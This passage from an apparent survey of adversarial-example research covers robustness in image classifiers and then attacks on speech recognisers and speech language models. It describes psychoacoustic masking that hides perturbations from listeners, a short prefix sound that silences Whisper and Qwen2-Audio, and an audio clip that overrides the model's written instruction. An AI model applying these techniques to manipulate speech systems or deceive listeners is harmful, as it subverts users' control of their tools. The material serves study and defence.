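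For CIFAR-10, nd (the number of training images times the number of input values per image) is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million. A network with 1.5 million parameters would need a slope of about 10 to memorise noisy labels, and a slope of 1 would take about 154 million parameters. Fitting the labels without regard to smoothness takes only about one parameter per example. The bound's estimates are probably too high for photographs, which vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels. The bound also concerns the steepest slope anywhere, while robust accuracy depends on slopes near real images.

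### Robust classifiers that are hard to find

Even with enough data and parameters, finding a robust classifier might take too long. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) constructs a task that a linear classifier learns easily. A robust classifier for the task also exists, and a modest number of examples contains enough information to identify it, but any *statistical query* algorithm would need exponentially many steps to find it. Such an algorithm receives approximate averages over the data rather than individual examples. Gradient descent on large batches roughly fits this description.

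This proof needs no unproven assumption, but it covers only that kind of algorithm. A follow-up the same year, written with Lee, extended the hardness result to all efficient algorithms. That proof assumes that pseudorandom generators exist, which are efficient procedures whose output no efficient algorithm can tell from true randomness. Both proofs use tasks built to be hard, and nobody has shown that recognising cats resembles those tasks.

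### What scale has bought

If data and size are the bottleneck, adding them should help, and it has. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 images from generative models. They then fitted the loss under attack with

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of images, and E a remainder that no amount of scale removes. Poorer artificial images raise both B and E. According to the fit, earlier record holders had used networks too large for their data. A network of 79 million parameters trained on more images beat one of 267 million by a point for the same computing budget. Scaling further gave the 73.71% that Amini and colleagues later built on.

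Even with perfect artificial images and unlimited computing, the fit levels off near 90%. Getting close to human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times what the record network needed, or 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end chips. These estimates extrapolate a long way from networks that reach 74%, so they suggest that the computing needed would be very large but don't reliably predict the amount.

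Wang and colleagues found no levelling off on ImageNet. They reduced the computing needed for adversarial training by using shrunken images and a one-step or two-step search for most of training, then finishing briefly with full-sized images and three steps. Their largest run used 5.12 billion image samples and about 12 times the computing of the previous best model. Using full-sized images and three steps throughout would have taken another 20 times as much.

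Their smaller runs separate the effects of network size and data. Moving to a larger network raised accuracy under a 20-step search by only 0.2 points when the training set was ImageNet's 1.3 million images, but by 2.2 points with 13 million. A more varied training set helped even when the number of training samples stayed the same. Clean accuracy rose along with robustness, from 73.0% in the smallest run compared to 83.3% in the largest. Larger scale can therefore recover much of the accuracy that adversarial training loses at a small scale, which fits Schmidt and colleagues' account better than the view that the trade-off is unavoidable.

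Without adversarial training, scaling up computation may not make a model more robust. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), a study of models that take images and text, found that extra computation at answer time improves results on clean data but not necessarily under attack. It helped considerably against attacks when training had already given the model a way to apply its security instructions to the attacked input.

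### Attacked images that people misread

Part of the error that remains after adversarial training comes from invalid test images. Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 CIFAR-10 images on which AutoAttack fooled their best network, and had three members of their team and GPT-4 label them. The people got about 64% right, and did 25% worse than on the originals. The researchers classed 727 of the attacked images as invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. On 39% of these invalid images, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network.

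If people would have correctly labelled every image the network got right, their accuracy on the whole test would be 90.46%. That is close to the level at which the fitted curve flattens, but the match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the perturbations were aimed at one network and three colleagues are a small sample. A more robust network would also face different images, and more of them might be invalid. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work by Gaziv and colleagues, which found that people are more easily fooled by perturbations made against robust networks. Without the 727 images, the network scores 79.49% and people an estimated 96.46%, so the gap stays about the same size.

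Preliminary results from Bartoldson and colleagues suggest that the perturbations used in adversarial training also produce invalid images, in which case the network learns from wrong labels. Nakkiran showed with black and white images that memorising wrong labels can make a network fragile, and Bubeck and Sellke's theorem gives a reason why fitting random labels requires steep slopes. Nobody has measured how much of the robustness gap comes from these wrong labels.

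### What robust networks respond to

The input gradient of an ordinary network looks like noise when displayed as a picture. Tsipras and colleagues found that the gradient of an adversarially trained network traces the edges and outlines of the object, and that a large perturbation against such a network produces an image resembling the new class. Adversarial training also shrinks the gradient, as predicted by the argument that many tiny changes add up. That argument doesn't explain the gradient's appearance, because smaller gradients alone would not produce these effects.

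Tanay and Griffin's 2016 tilted-boundary explanation predicts this change, because removing the tilt turns the gradient towards the real differences between classes. Ilyas and colleagues' explanation based on non-robust features predicts it too. In Tsipras and colleagues' example, a robust classifier drops the numbers that correlate weakly with the label and keeps the one that correlates strongly. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a 2019 review, reports that real networks similarly tend, after PGD training, to use only features that correlate strongly with the label.

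Adversarial training also lowers the measured dimension of the images a network accepts, though perhaps as a side effect. Its effect on superposition varies between networks. Amini and colleagues' method more directly tests the idea that attacks work through many small internal shifts. It erases small deviations, which would stop the perturbation in the earlier "dog" example. The gain in robust accuracy is consistent with this idea, if it holds up against an attack designed to work around the missing gradients. Amini and colleagues instead attribute the gain to non-robust features that adversarial training weakens without removing, and the result can't distinguish the two explanations.

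The increase from 44% to about 75% on unchanged test images also supports the earlier estimates that the geometry of the data allows far more robustness than the first networks achieved.

A robust network with recognisable gradients may still categorise images differently from people. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, on each of which two of four robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. The classifiers' average agreement with people had to be 50%, because exactly one of the two could match a given person's choice on each picture. Individually, they agreed with people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, so none matched people noticeably better than the others. People's answers were nevertheless predictable, since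 the majority choice of other viewers matched a person's answer at least 85% of the time.

In a fairer comparison, 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures matched individual people 67.3% of the time, while people matched one another 81.3% of the time. More robust classifiers did not match people better. Adversarial training constrains a network's outputs only close to its training images, and these pictures were not restricted to that region.

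### Robustness without adversarial training

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation, so alternatives are attractive. Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed one in *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024). Their defence gives a network noisy copies of the image at several resolutions and combines predictions from its intermediate and final layers into a single answer. They hoped that one small perturbation could not fool all these predictions at once.

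Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that the defence's random noise and its way of combining predictions hid the gradient. Using standard remedies for hidden gradients, they cut robust accuracy at 8/255 from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. (They corrected a first version in which a bug made the perturbations ten times larger than the budget allowed.) Perturbations against the defended network still looked meaningful to people, so a network can have recognisable gradients, as robust models do, and still have very little robustness.

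## How speech recognition turns a small disturbance into a wrong transcript

Most of the experiments so far used photographs. An image classifier usually takes the pixels as they are and gives one label. Most speech recognisers convert the sound into a map of its frequencies before the neural network receives it, and every speech recogniser has to turn the network's output into a sentence of unknown length. Both of these extra stages affect what a small disturbance can do.

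### From samples to mel bands

OpenAI's Whisper handles speech in 30-second stretches of 480,000 samples each. Mintlify's *log mel spectrogram*, a documentation page for the model's code, gives the settings of the conversion, which works as follows:

1. The code cuts the samples into overlapping windows of 25 milliseconds, starting a new one every 10 milliseconds. A stretch yields 3,000 of these *frames*.
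2. A Fourier transform splits each frame into 201 frequencies between 0 and 8,000 Hz. Squaring the strength of each frequency gives its energy.
3. A set of filters pools neighbouring frequencies into 80 *mel bands*, which are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones, much like the resolution of human hearing.
4. The code takes the base-10 logarithm of the energy in each band.

The Fourier transform of a sum is the sum of the transforms, so the disturbance at first just adds its own frequencies to those of the speech. Pooling the frequencies into 80 bands then discards some detail. *WaveGuard* explains that engineers then take the logarithm to match the way people perceive loudness. The network receives the result, a log-mel spectrogram of 80 bands by 3,000 time frames. Changing one audio sample affects two or three frames and can affect every band in them.

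### What the logarithm does to quiet cells

Suppose a disturbance adds 0.00001 to the energy of two cells. One holds a loud vowel with an energy of 0.1, and the base-10 logarithm of its energy rises by 0.00004. The other is nearly silent, with an energy of 0.000001, and its logarithm rises by 1.04, from −6 to −4.96. The same disturbance changes the quiet cell's logarithm about 24,000 times as much as the loud cell's.

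That ratio is too high for real sound, because the amplitudes of sound waves add, not their energies. If the disturbance is in step with the speech, the loud cell rises by 0.009 and the quiet one by 1.24, still a ratio of about 140.

Whisper's code limits the effect. The copy on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, first raises any energy below 10⁻¹⁰ to that value. After taking logarithms, it raises any cell more than 8 units (80 dB) below the loudest cell to that level. It then adds 4 and divides by 4, so a change of 1.04 reaches the network as 0.26. If the loudest cell in a recording has an energy of 1,000, the floor is 0.00001, and the quiet cell in the example would rise by only 0.04 before the division. If the loudest cell has an energy of 10, the floor is 0.0000001, which is too low to affect the quiet cell.

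The floor, 80 dB below the loudest cell, is too low to remove the perturbations that researchers use. For example, a perturbation might be 35 dB quieter than the speech and spread evenly over the grid. Even if the loudest cell is 30 dB above the average, the perturbation is 65 dB below that cell, which is still 15 dB above the floor.

Studies of how to detect adversarial audio confirm that perturbations reach the parts of the spectrogram where speech has little energy. *On the Detection of Adaptive Adversarial Attacks in Speaker Verification Systems* (2022), which covers systems that check who is talking, plots a perturbation whose energy spreads evenly over time and frequency, much like white noise. The altered recording was visibly louder than the original in the high bands, where speech is quiet. *Leveraging Domain Features for Detecting Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Speech Recognition*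 (2022) reports the same for speech recognisers and suggests looking for attacks at high frequencies. *Mel Frequency Spectral Domain Defenses against Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems* (2022), however, found that perturbations from an untargeted search changed some mel bands more than others.

None of this shows that the quiet cells cause the errors, and no experiment appears to have isolated the effect of the logarithm. The closest is *Revisiting Acoustic Features for Robust ASR* (Shah and Raj, 2024), which trained similar recognisers on different versions of the frequency map and attacked each with PGD. The standard log-mel version lost the most accuracy. But a version that took the logarithm without pooling frequencies into mel bands was the second most robust, ahead of several that used a cube root, which magnifies quiet cells much less. If the logarithm were the main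 weakness, the cube-root versions should have beaten both versions that used it.

Two other observations support the same conclusion. Wav2vec 2.0, a recogniser that works directly on the samples without taking a logarithm, is also easy to fool. White noise as loud as the speech puts about 3,000 times as much energy into the quiet cells as a perturbation at 35 dB, but it does less damage to the transcripts from Whisper's largest model. The logarithm lets a faint disturbance make a large change to the network's input, but most large changes of this kind are harmless.

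### From the network's output to a sentence

The network combines information across frames, so its computation for each moment also depends on the surrounding sound. Recognisers then produce text using one of two main methods.

With *connectionist temporal classification* (CTC), the network chooses a symbol for each frame. DeepSpeech, the recogniser that Carlini and Wagner attacked, uses 50 frames a second. Its symbols are the letters a to z, the space and a *blank*, which means "no new symbol". To get the text, the software merges repeated symbols and then deletes the blanks. If the blank is written as a dash, "cc-att" becomes "cat" and "bo-ok" becomes "book". Without the blank between the two o's, "book" would become "bok".

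Many sequences of symbols reduce to the same text, so the probability of a text is the sum of their probabilities. Suppose a recording has two frames, and the network gives "a" a probability of 0.6 in the first and 0.5 in the second, with the rest going to the blank, written "-". The text "a" can arise as "aa" (0.30), "a-" (0.30) or "-a" (0.20), so its probability is 0.80. The training loss is the negative logarithm of this sum for the correct text. An efficient algorithm computes the loss without listing the sequences, and an attacker can compute its gradient with respect to the audio samples.

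Whisper instead writes its transcript one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its encoder turns the spectrogram into an internal representation, and its decoder chooses each token based on that representation and the tokens already written. The decoder starts from markers for the language and the task, and stops when it produces an end marker. A wrong token can do more harm than a wrong symbol in a CTC sequence, because the decoder uses it as context for every later choice.

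### Any sentence the attacker chooses

Early attacks on speech networks could cause errors, but they could only produce a chosen transcript if it sounded like the original. In 2018 Carlini and Wagner removed that limit for attackers with white-box access. They chose ten wrong sentences for each of 100 recordings and made DeepSpeech produce the exact sentence every time. The perturbation's peak was on average 31 dB below the recording's, roughly the difference between the background noise in a quiet room and a person talking in it.

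The required size depended on the task:

| What the recogniser had to output | Size of the perturbation relative to the recording |
|---|---|
| Nothing, although someone is speaking | below −45 dB |
| A chosen sentence, if the decoder just takes the likeliest symbol in each frame | −38 dB on average |
| A chosen sentence | −31 dB on average |
| A chosen sentence, starting from classical music | −20 dB on average |
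| Text at the maximum rate of 50 characters a second | −18 dB on average |

Producing an empty transcript took a perturbation with less than a fifth of the amplitude needed to produce a sentence. This makes sense under CTC, where an empty transcript needs only blanks or spaces, while a sentence needs particular letters in the right order. Each extra character in the target raised the perturbation needed by about 0.1 dB. Longer recordings were easier to alter, which Carlini and Wagner attribute partly to silence being easy to produce. A long recording contains many sounds, so the perturbation can suppress the unwanted ones and keep those that fit the target.

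These perturbations stopped producing the chosen sentence when the recording was played through a loudspeaker, or when random noise was added that was too faint to affect the transcript of ordinary speech. Perturbations that still worked after MP3 compression had to be about 15 dB larger.

### Where the straight line fails

Carlini and Wagner also examined why a single step along the sign of the gradient fails to produce chosen sentences. They plotted the loss along that direction and along the direction of a perturbation they already knew to work. The loss fell faster at first along the gradient-sign direction, but levelled off far above the value at which the transcript changes. Along the other direction, it fell more slowly at first but eventually reached that value.

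They concluded that the linearity hypothesis does not hold for audio, and attributed this to the frequency conversion and the many rounds of the recurrent network. The logarithm alone can cause such a stall. In the quiet cell above, extrapolating from the slope at the starting energy gives a rise of 4.3 when the disturbance adds 0.00001, but the actual rise is 1.04. A search that takes small steps and recomputes the slope each time can correct for this, while a single large step cannot.

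The stall is evidence against a strong form of the hypothesis, in which the gradient at the original input is enough to reach any wrong answer. It is weaker evidence against the idea that many tiny changes add up. A single step still made DeepSpeech mistranscribe speech when the attack did not need a particular wrong transcript, and repeated small steps produced the chosen sentence by combining tiny changes to thousands of samples. An exact sentence is also much harder to produce than a wrong label on a photograph, because dozens of frames must have the right output at once. The plot covers one example on a 2018 recogniser, so it illustrates the problem but does not show how common it is.

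### Hiding a perturbation from the ear

An L∞ limit spreads a perturbation evenly over a recording, so people can hear it in the quiet parts. *Dompteur* describes limits of human hearing that can hide a perturbation better. Each frequency has a threshold below which a person hears nothing, even in a silent room. A loud sound raises the threshold for nearby frequencies, so a loud tone at 1,000 Hz can hide a fainter one at a nearby frequency. This is called *frequency masking*. *Temporal masking* hides faint sounds for up to a few hundred milliseconds after a loud one, and briefly before it. The MP3 format keeps files small by discarding sound that masking makes inaudible.

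In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018), Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues calculated the hearing thresholds used in MP3 compression for each recording, then used them to steer the perturbation towards sound that listeners would miss. They attacked Kaldi, a widely used toolkit in which a neural network estimates the speech sounds in each frame and a separate search finds the most likely words. Up to 98% of attempts produced the chosen text.

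Twenty-two people then transcribed original and altered recordings in a soundproof room. The word error rates were 12.59% for the originals and 12.61% for the altered versions. Both are high because the sentences were difficult and none of the listeners was a native English speaker. Nobody made out the hidden text, even when hearing the perturbation alone. In a separate test of sound quality, listeners rated the masked versions clearly above perturbations made without thresholds but usually below the originals, so the alterations were still audible.

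Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, made the perturbation harder to hear. They attacked Lingvo, a Google recogniser that writes its transcript step by step, and penalised any part of the perturbation that rose above the masking threshold. Lingvo produced the attackers' chosen sentence exactly in all 1,000 attempts, whereas it got only 58.6% of sentences completely right on the unaltered recordings.

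One study recruited 80 people online and asked them to listen for differences. Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi asked 25 colleagues and friends similar questions in *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023). They used a more detailed model of masking and a different recogniser. Both studies also tested perturbations made without masking.

| Judgement | Qin and colleagues: unaltered | Qin and colleagues: ordinary | Qin and colleagues: masked | Ettenhofer and colleagues: unaltered | Ettenhofer and colleagues: ordinary | Ettenhofer and colleagues: masked |
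|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sounds clean | 81% | 34% | 77% | 82% | 14% | 36% |
| Sounds identical to the original | 85% | 24% | 76% | 90% | 0% | 44% |
| Listener picks out the original from a pair | – | 82% | 66% | – | 80% | 80% |

In the 2019 test, listeners who heard one recording by itself did not judge the masked version significantly noisier than the original. Listeners in the 2023 test found the masked version easy to spot, though they transcribed the speech correctly in every version. The two tests used different recognisers, masking models and listeners, so the newer figures don't refute the older ones, but they show that masking doesn't guarantee that a disturbance is inaudible.

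Ettenhofer and colleagues also show that signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is a poor predictor of what people hear. Their masked perturbations had an average SNR of 7 dB and their ordinary ones 23 dB, so the masked perturbations carried about 37 times as much energy, yet listeners preferred them. Shah and Raj designed features in which each frequency band suppresses its neighbours, as in human hearing. To produce a chosen sentence, a masked attack on a recogniser with these features needed a perturbation at an SNR of 8.6 dB, compared with 21.3 dB for a similar recogniser with log-mel features. They inferred that people would clearly hear the attack. That is plausible, but given how poorly SNR predicts this, it would take a listening test to confirm. They also used only ten recordings.

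Masked perturbations work because a recogniser responds to sound that people can't hear. *Dompteur* aimed to make adversarial examples noticeable to people rather than prevent them, so it removed the inaudible parts of the audio, along with frequencies outside the range of the human voice, and trained Kaldi on what was left. The recogniser kept most of its accuracy. Attackers who knew about the change could still succeed, but their perturbations became much louder, and 355 people in an online listening test easily distinguished the altered recordings from normal ones.

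Perturbations that have to work when played in a room are harder to hide. Qin and colleagues made a version that still worked about half the time after simulated echoes, but 83% of listeners heard noise in it. When Ettenhofer and colleagues played their recordings through a loudspeaker in an office, the recogniser never transcribed the full target phrase in the main tests. After they matched the simulated echoes to the room, it transcribed one short target phrase in full 8.4% of the time.

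### Whisper under noise and under attack

DeepSpeech and Kaldi are old systems trained on far less speech than Whisper. Whisper's hundreds of thousands of hours of training recordings protect it well against noise but hardly at all against untargeted perturbations. In 2022, Olivier and Raj tested this by using PGD under an L2 limit to perturb 75 recordings of people reading audiobooks. They compared Whisper with a SpeechBrain recogniser of similar design trained only on audiobooks. The table gives word error rates for the multilingual versions of Whisper.

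| Recogniser | Parameters | Clean speech | White noise as loud as the speech | Adversarial, 40 dB | Adversarial, 35 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechBrain | 165 million | 2.4% | 89.1% | 63.2% | 75.9% |
| Whisper tiny | 39 million | 5.8% | 93.2% | 96.1% | 103% |
| Whisper base | 74 million | 3.4% | 77.9% | 80.4% | 90.3% |
| Whisper small | 244 million | 2.0% | 52.0% | 61.5% | 75.4% |
| Whisper medium | 769 million | 1.5% | 36.5% | 38.9% | 49.5% |
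| Whisper large | 1,550 million | 1.6% | 32.6% | 34.1% | 45.3% |

The SpeechBrain model and Whisper small are the closest in size. Whisper small made far fewer errors in white noise (52.0% against 89.1%), but the two were almost equal under attack (75.4% and 75.9%). Larger models did better on both tests, though even the largest got nearly half its words wrong at 35 dB.

Making Whisper output a particular sentence was harder. For the large model, the search succeeded on 14 of 17 recordings (82.4%), with an average SNR of 26.6 dB. It always succeeded on the SpeechBrain model, at 37 dB, so the perturbations for Whisper large needed about three times the amplitude. Olivier and Raj found that the first token of the transcript was especially hard to change. They suggest that multilingual training may make Whisper more resistant, because the English-only versions were easier to control.

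Multilingual models can also be attacked through language identification, which Whisper performs before it transcribes. A perturbation at 45 dB made the medium-sized Whisper model choose the wrong language. For Armenian and Lithuanian, which were rare in its training data, the word error rate rose above 100%, and the output was mostly a meaningless mix of two languages. A single perturbation at about 40 dB, applied to every recording, raised the error rate by 20 to 40 percentage points across the languages tested.

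### Adding noise as a defence

Since Whisper handles random noise well, Olivier and Raj tried a defence called *randomised smoothing*, which adds fresh random noise to every recording before transcription. The adversarial pattern is then only a small part of a larger random disturbance. They tested the defence on Whisper base at two noise levels, given as standard deviations on a scale where the loudest possible sample is 1.

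| Added noise | Clean speech | Adversarial, 40 dB | Adversarial, 35 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4% | 80.4% | 90.3% |
| 0.02 | 9.6% | 21.4% | 35.6% |
| 0.03 | 18.9% | 27.8% | 37.6% |

The weaker noise cut the word error rate under attack from 90.3% to 35.6%, but nearly tripled it on clean speech. The stronger noise did worse on every measure. A user who rarely faces an attack would therefore get less accurate transcripts of ordinary recordings, although the loss might be smaller with a larger model, which copes better with noise.

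The figures measured under attack may also be too favourable, because averaging the gradient over many runs can overcome defences that depend on randomness. The method's mathematical guarantee covers only perturbations within an L2 limit. These results date from 2022 and are for the simplest form of the defence.

### Silencing Whisper with a short sound

A disturbance can change the transcript without overlapping the speech. In *Muting Whisper*, Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) placed a 0.64-second sound before each recording and left the speech unchanged. They optimised one sound for each model so that the decoder's first token would be the end marker, which produces an empty transcript. Across eight versions of Whisper, this worked on 97.8% to 99.7% of test recordings, which normally produced about 18 words each. A random sound of the same length had no effect.

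This attack exploits word-by-word decoding, where one early decision can end the transcript, so it does not need to distort any words. The recordings it failed to silence were much longer than average, at 43 to 75 words. Their transcripts still came out shorter, almost entirely because words were missing.

Raina and colleagues measured how strongly the first token depended on each part of the input. In the smallest model, when the attack worked, the gradient with respect to the added sound was about 170 times as large as that with respect to the speech. When the attack failed, the speech had the larger gradient. The added sound's frequency map is almost uniform, so a listener would probably hear a moment of quiet static.

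The same sounds made Whisper produce no text for more than 90% of recordings from lectures, television and volunteers reading aloud. They were less reliable when Whisper was translating speech into English instead of transcribing it. The smallest model still produced no text at least 94% of the time, but the medium one did so for only 10.5% of French recordings and 50.7% of German ones. The decoder starts from a different task marker when it translates, so a sound that triggers the end marker in one mode may not trigger it in the other.

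### Disturbing speech as it happens

An attacker who wants to disrupt live speech has to produce the perturbation before hearing the words it will cover. Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Unspoken*, studied how much damage is possible under that restriction. Their system received the first one to four seconds of a recording, and a language model predicted the words that would follow. A second network then used the audio and the prediction to generate a perturbation for a three-second window, at an SNR of 20 dB. The target recogniser was wav2vec 2.0, which uses CTC.

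In the most damaging setting, the word error rate rose from 2.05% to 35.63%, although the perturbation covered only three seconds of each recording. White noise of the same strength changed the rate by no more than 0.2 percentage points. The most damaging setting assumes that the perturbation is ready the moment the system stops listening, but generating one took 0.6 seconds on average. With a delay of half a second or a second, the word error rate was between 11% and 21%, which is a better guide to how the system could affect live speech.

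Xie and colleagues credit the language model for the gain, because a version without any text averaged 15.6% at zero delay, compared with 27.9% for the full system. With a delay, the gap shrank to two or three percentage points. Giving the system the recogniser's transcript of the coming words, instead of a guess, made it less effective in most settings, including all those without a delay, so the text's contribution is not accurate knowledge of what the speaker will say. The results also vary sharply between similar settings. With three seconds of listening, the rate falls from 21.17% to 11.32% when the delay grows from half a second to one second, but with four seconds of listening it barely changes. Chance differences between training runs could explain part of this.

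The study's comparison with PGD also makes the new system look better than it should. PGD had the whole recording and the correct transcript, yet it reached only 17.01%, compared with 35.63% for the new system. A well-run search with more information and the same limit on size should do at least as well, because it could have found the same perturbation. Like the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues listed, this suggests that the PGD search stopped well short of the worst case. The 35.63% is therefore a lower bound on how badly a perturbation of that size and length can damage the transcript.

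## Why speech language models react to small changes in their audio input

A speech language model takes a recording and a written instruction, such as "Translate this into French", and answers in text or speech, whereas a speech recogniser only transcribes words. A small disturbance in the sound can therefore change which task the speech language model performs or whether it answers at all, as well as which words it recognises. How much of the disturbance reaches the language model depends on the form in which it receives the sound.

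### Words, vectors or codes

In the oldest design, called a *cascade*, a speech recogniser transcribes the audio and a text model responds to the transcript. A perturbation therefore matters only if it changes a word in the transcript. Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, point out that changing the transcript is enough to influence the text model's output. But gradients from that output can't be passed back to the audio, because choosing a word is a discrete step. An attacker instead has to search for a perturbation that produces a particular transcript, as the attacks on DeepSpeech did.

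*Never Stop Speaking* (Cheng, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a move from cascades to end-to-end models, which need no intermediate transcript. Many of these build on how a text model processes its input. The text model replaces each token with a vector, or list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and every later layer operates on such vectors. A speech encoder can also supply vectors if a small extra module, the *projection*, converts them to the format of word embeddings.

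Ma, Qian and colleagues (2025) studied two open models with this design in *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs*. Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio uses Whisper's encoder, merges its outputs in pairs and maps them into the embedding space of a seven-billion-parameter language model. One second of sound becomes 25 vectors. IBM's Granite-Speech compresses every 15 encoder outputs into three vectors.

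In this design, audio reaches the language model as continuous vectors, without being mapped to a fixed set of tokens. Any small change to the sound therefore shifts the vectors slightly, and the gradient of any output word can be traced back to every audio sample. The vectors don't have to match the embedding of any word, so the language model can receive inputs that no text could produce.

Other models turn the sound into discrete codes. A tokeniser compares each short stretch of sound with a fixed list and passes on only the index of the closest entry. If the entries are 0 and 1, a disturbance that moves a value from 0.2 to 0.3 disappears, because both round to 0, but one that moves it from 0.48 to 0.52 changes the result from 0 to 1. Rounding also has no useful gradient, one of the problems Athalye and colleagues found in failed defences for images. Ziv and colleagues credit earlier work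 by Kang and colleagues with overcoming this problem for sound, so discrete codes make attacks harder to find but do not guarantee robustness.

| Design | What the language model receives | When a small change gets through | Gradient from the answer back to the sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recogniser plus text model | Words | When it changes a word | Stops at the transcript |
| Discrete sound codes | Entries from a fixed list | When it moves a stretch of sound closer to another entry | Stops at the rounding, though attackers can approximate it |
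| Encoder plus projection | Vectors of real numbers | Always, to some degree | Reaches every sample |

### How much room each input offers

Gradient search works badly on text because the gradient usually points towards a place where there is no word, and the nearest real word may be too far away for the gradient to predict its effect. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) used brute force to find short texts that made the language model GPT-2 produce a very unlikely word, so they knew that solutions existed. Two leading text-search methods solved only 11.1% and 3.1% of the same problems, and 30.6% and 9.5% when they could change ten times as many tokens.

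When the group searched over the pixels of an image instead, all four versions of image-and-text models they tried produced the chosen phrase every time. They set no effective limit on the size of the change, so this result shows how easy continuous inputs are to search, but not how small a change can be. Other researchers published a stronger text search later in 2023, so the low success rates for text reflect the methods available at the time.

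Audio can be changed in far more ways than text, as a rough count of bits shows. A 16-bit audio sample that can move by up to 32 levels in either direction, a thousandth of full scale, has 65 possible values, or about 6 bits. At 16,000 samples a second, that is about 96,000 bits per second. In one second a person says two or three words, or about three tokens. Choosing each token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 16 bits, so the text has about 50 bits. The audio figure is nearly 2,000 times larger, even though it counts only faint changes and the text figure allows every word to be replaced. A tokeniser that produced 25 codes a second from a list of 1,024 would pass on at most 250 bits a second.

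The 96,000 bits are only an upper bound on what someone could use to control a model. Two perturbations that differ by one level in one sample count as separate options, but the model will almost certainly respond to both the same way. The spectrogram keeps fewer numbers (8,000 a second with 80 mel bands) than the recording has samples, and most changes that remain in it don't affect the answer. Nobody appears to have measured how many of the bits are usable.

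### What it costs to control an output

Text models offer a measurement of this kind. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, bypassed the words and changed the embedding vectors directly, which is roughly the position of someone who controls the sound in an encoder-plus-projection model. He gave a model a random text, allowed a search to alter the vectors of its first *a* tokens, and asked for a particular random continuation. He then found the longest continuation, t_max, that the search could force in half of its attempts. It grew in proportion to the number of vectors:

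t_max = κ · a.

For a model with 1.4 billion parameters, κ was about 128, so an attacker who controlled the vector of a single token could dictate about 128 output tokens exactly. Changing only a quarter of the numbers in each vector, or requiring the same perturbation to work on four texts, cut that number to about a quarter.

Fort also used κ to calculate the number of input bits needed per output bit. A vector of d numbers stored in 16 bits each contains 16d bits, and each output token takes log₂V bits, where V is the vocabulary size. The ratio is therefore 16d / (κ · log₂V).

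| Model and method | Numbers in each vector | Output tokens controlled per input token | Input bits per output bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70 million parameters | 512 | 24.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia, 410 million | 1,024 | 70.1 | 15.0 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.3 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 2,560 | 104.9 | 25.0 |
| Phi-1, 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 42.8 | 49.0 |
| Pythia, 70 million, swapping whole words | – | 0.12 | 8.3 |

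Across the Pythia family, an attacker must control between 15 and 25 bits of a model's activations to control one bit of its output, although the largest model has 40 times as many parameters as the smallest. Phi-1, which was trained on different data, requires about twice as many bits. Swapping tokens requires only 8.3 bits, but most of that gap may come from counting 16 bits for each activation value, since Fort notes that models may not use them all. If the smallest Pythia model used only about six, both methods would require the same number of bits.

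Fort takes the law as support for the idea that adversarial examples exist because inputs have many more dimensions than outputs. The law is weaker support than it seems, because no one can force more bits out of a model than they put in, so some linear ceiling must exist whatever causes the vulnerability. The experiment found that a search can reach about a twentieth of that ceiling. Fort also put no limit on the size of the changes, so his results measure how much output someone can dictate, but not how small a change is enough to do it. At 25 input bits for each output bit, one second of audio at 96,000 bits per second would be enough to dictate about 245 tokens. That is not a prediction, because sound reaches the language model only through an encoder, which can't produce every possible vector.

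### Silence, a changed task and answers that run on

Ma and colleagues placed a fixed clip of noise-like sound before each recording and left the speech unchanged. They optimised the clip to make Qwen2-Audio's first output the marker that ends an answer, as Raina, Ma and colleagues had done with Whisper. Qwen2-Audio needed a longer clip than Whisper. A 0.64-second clip never made it end its answer immediately, but a 1.6-second clip did so for 95.8% of recordings and a 3.2-second clip for 99.9%. When they limited the clip's amplitude to 0.005 of full scale, it still worked on 97.2% of recordings. They call such clips imperceptible but did not run a listening test, and a clip that comes before the speech has no louder sound to hide it.

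Granite-Speech was harder to silence. The 3.2-second clip made it return an empty answer on 98.5% of recordings when it always chose the most likely next token, but on 46.0% when it compared several complete candidate answers. The second procedure favoured longer answers, which made an empty one less likely to be chosen.

The group also used an audio clip to override the written instruction. When they asked Qwen2-Audio to translate English speech into French, it normally answered mostly in French. With the clip, it produced an English transcript with a word error rate of 6.3%, close to the 5.2% it achieved when asked for a transcript. The clip worked just as well when the instruction asked for Chinese, which the group had not optimised it for. The language model processes the sound and the instruction as one sequence of vectors, so vectors from the sound can affect the same computations as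 the words of the instruction.

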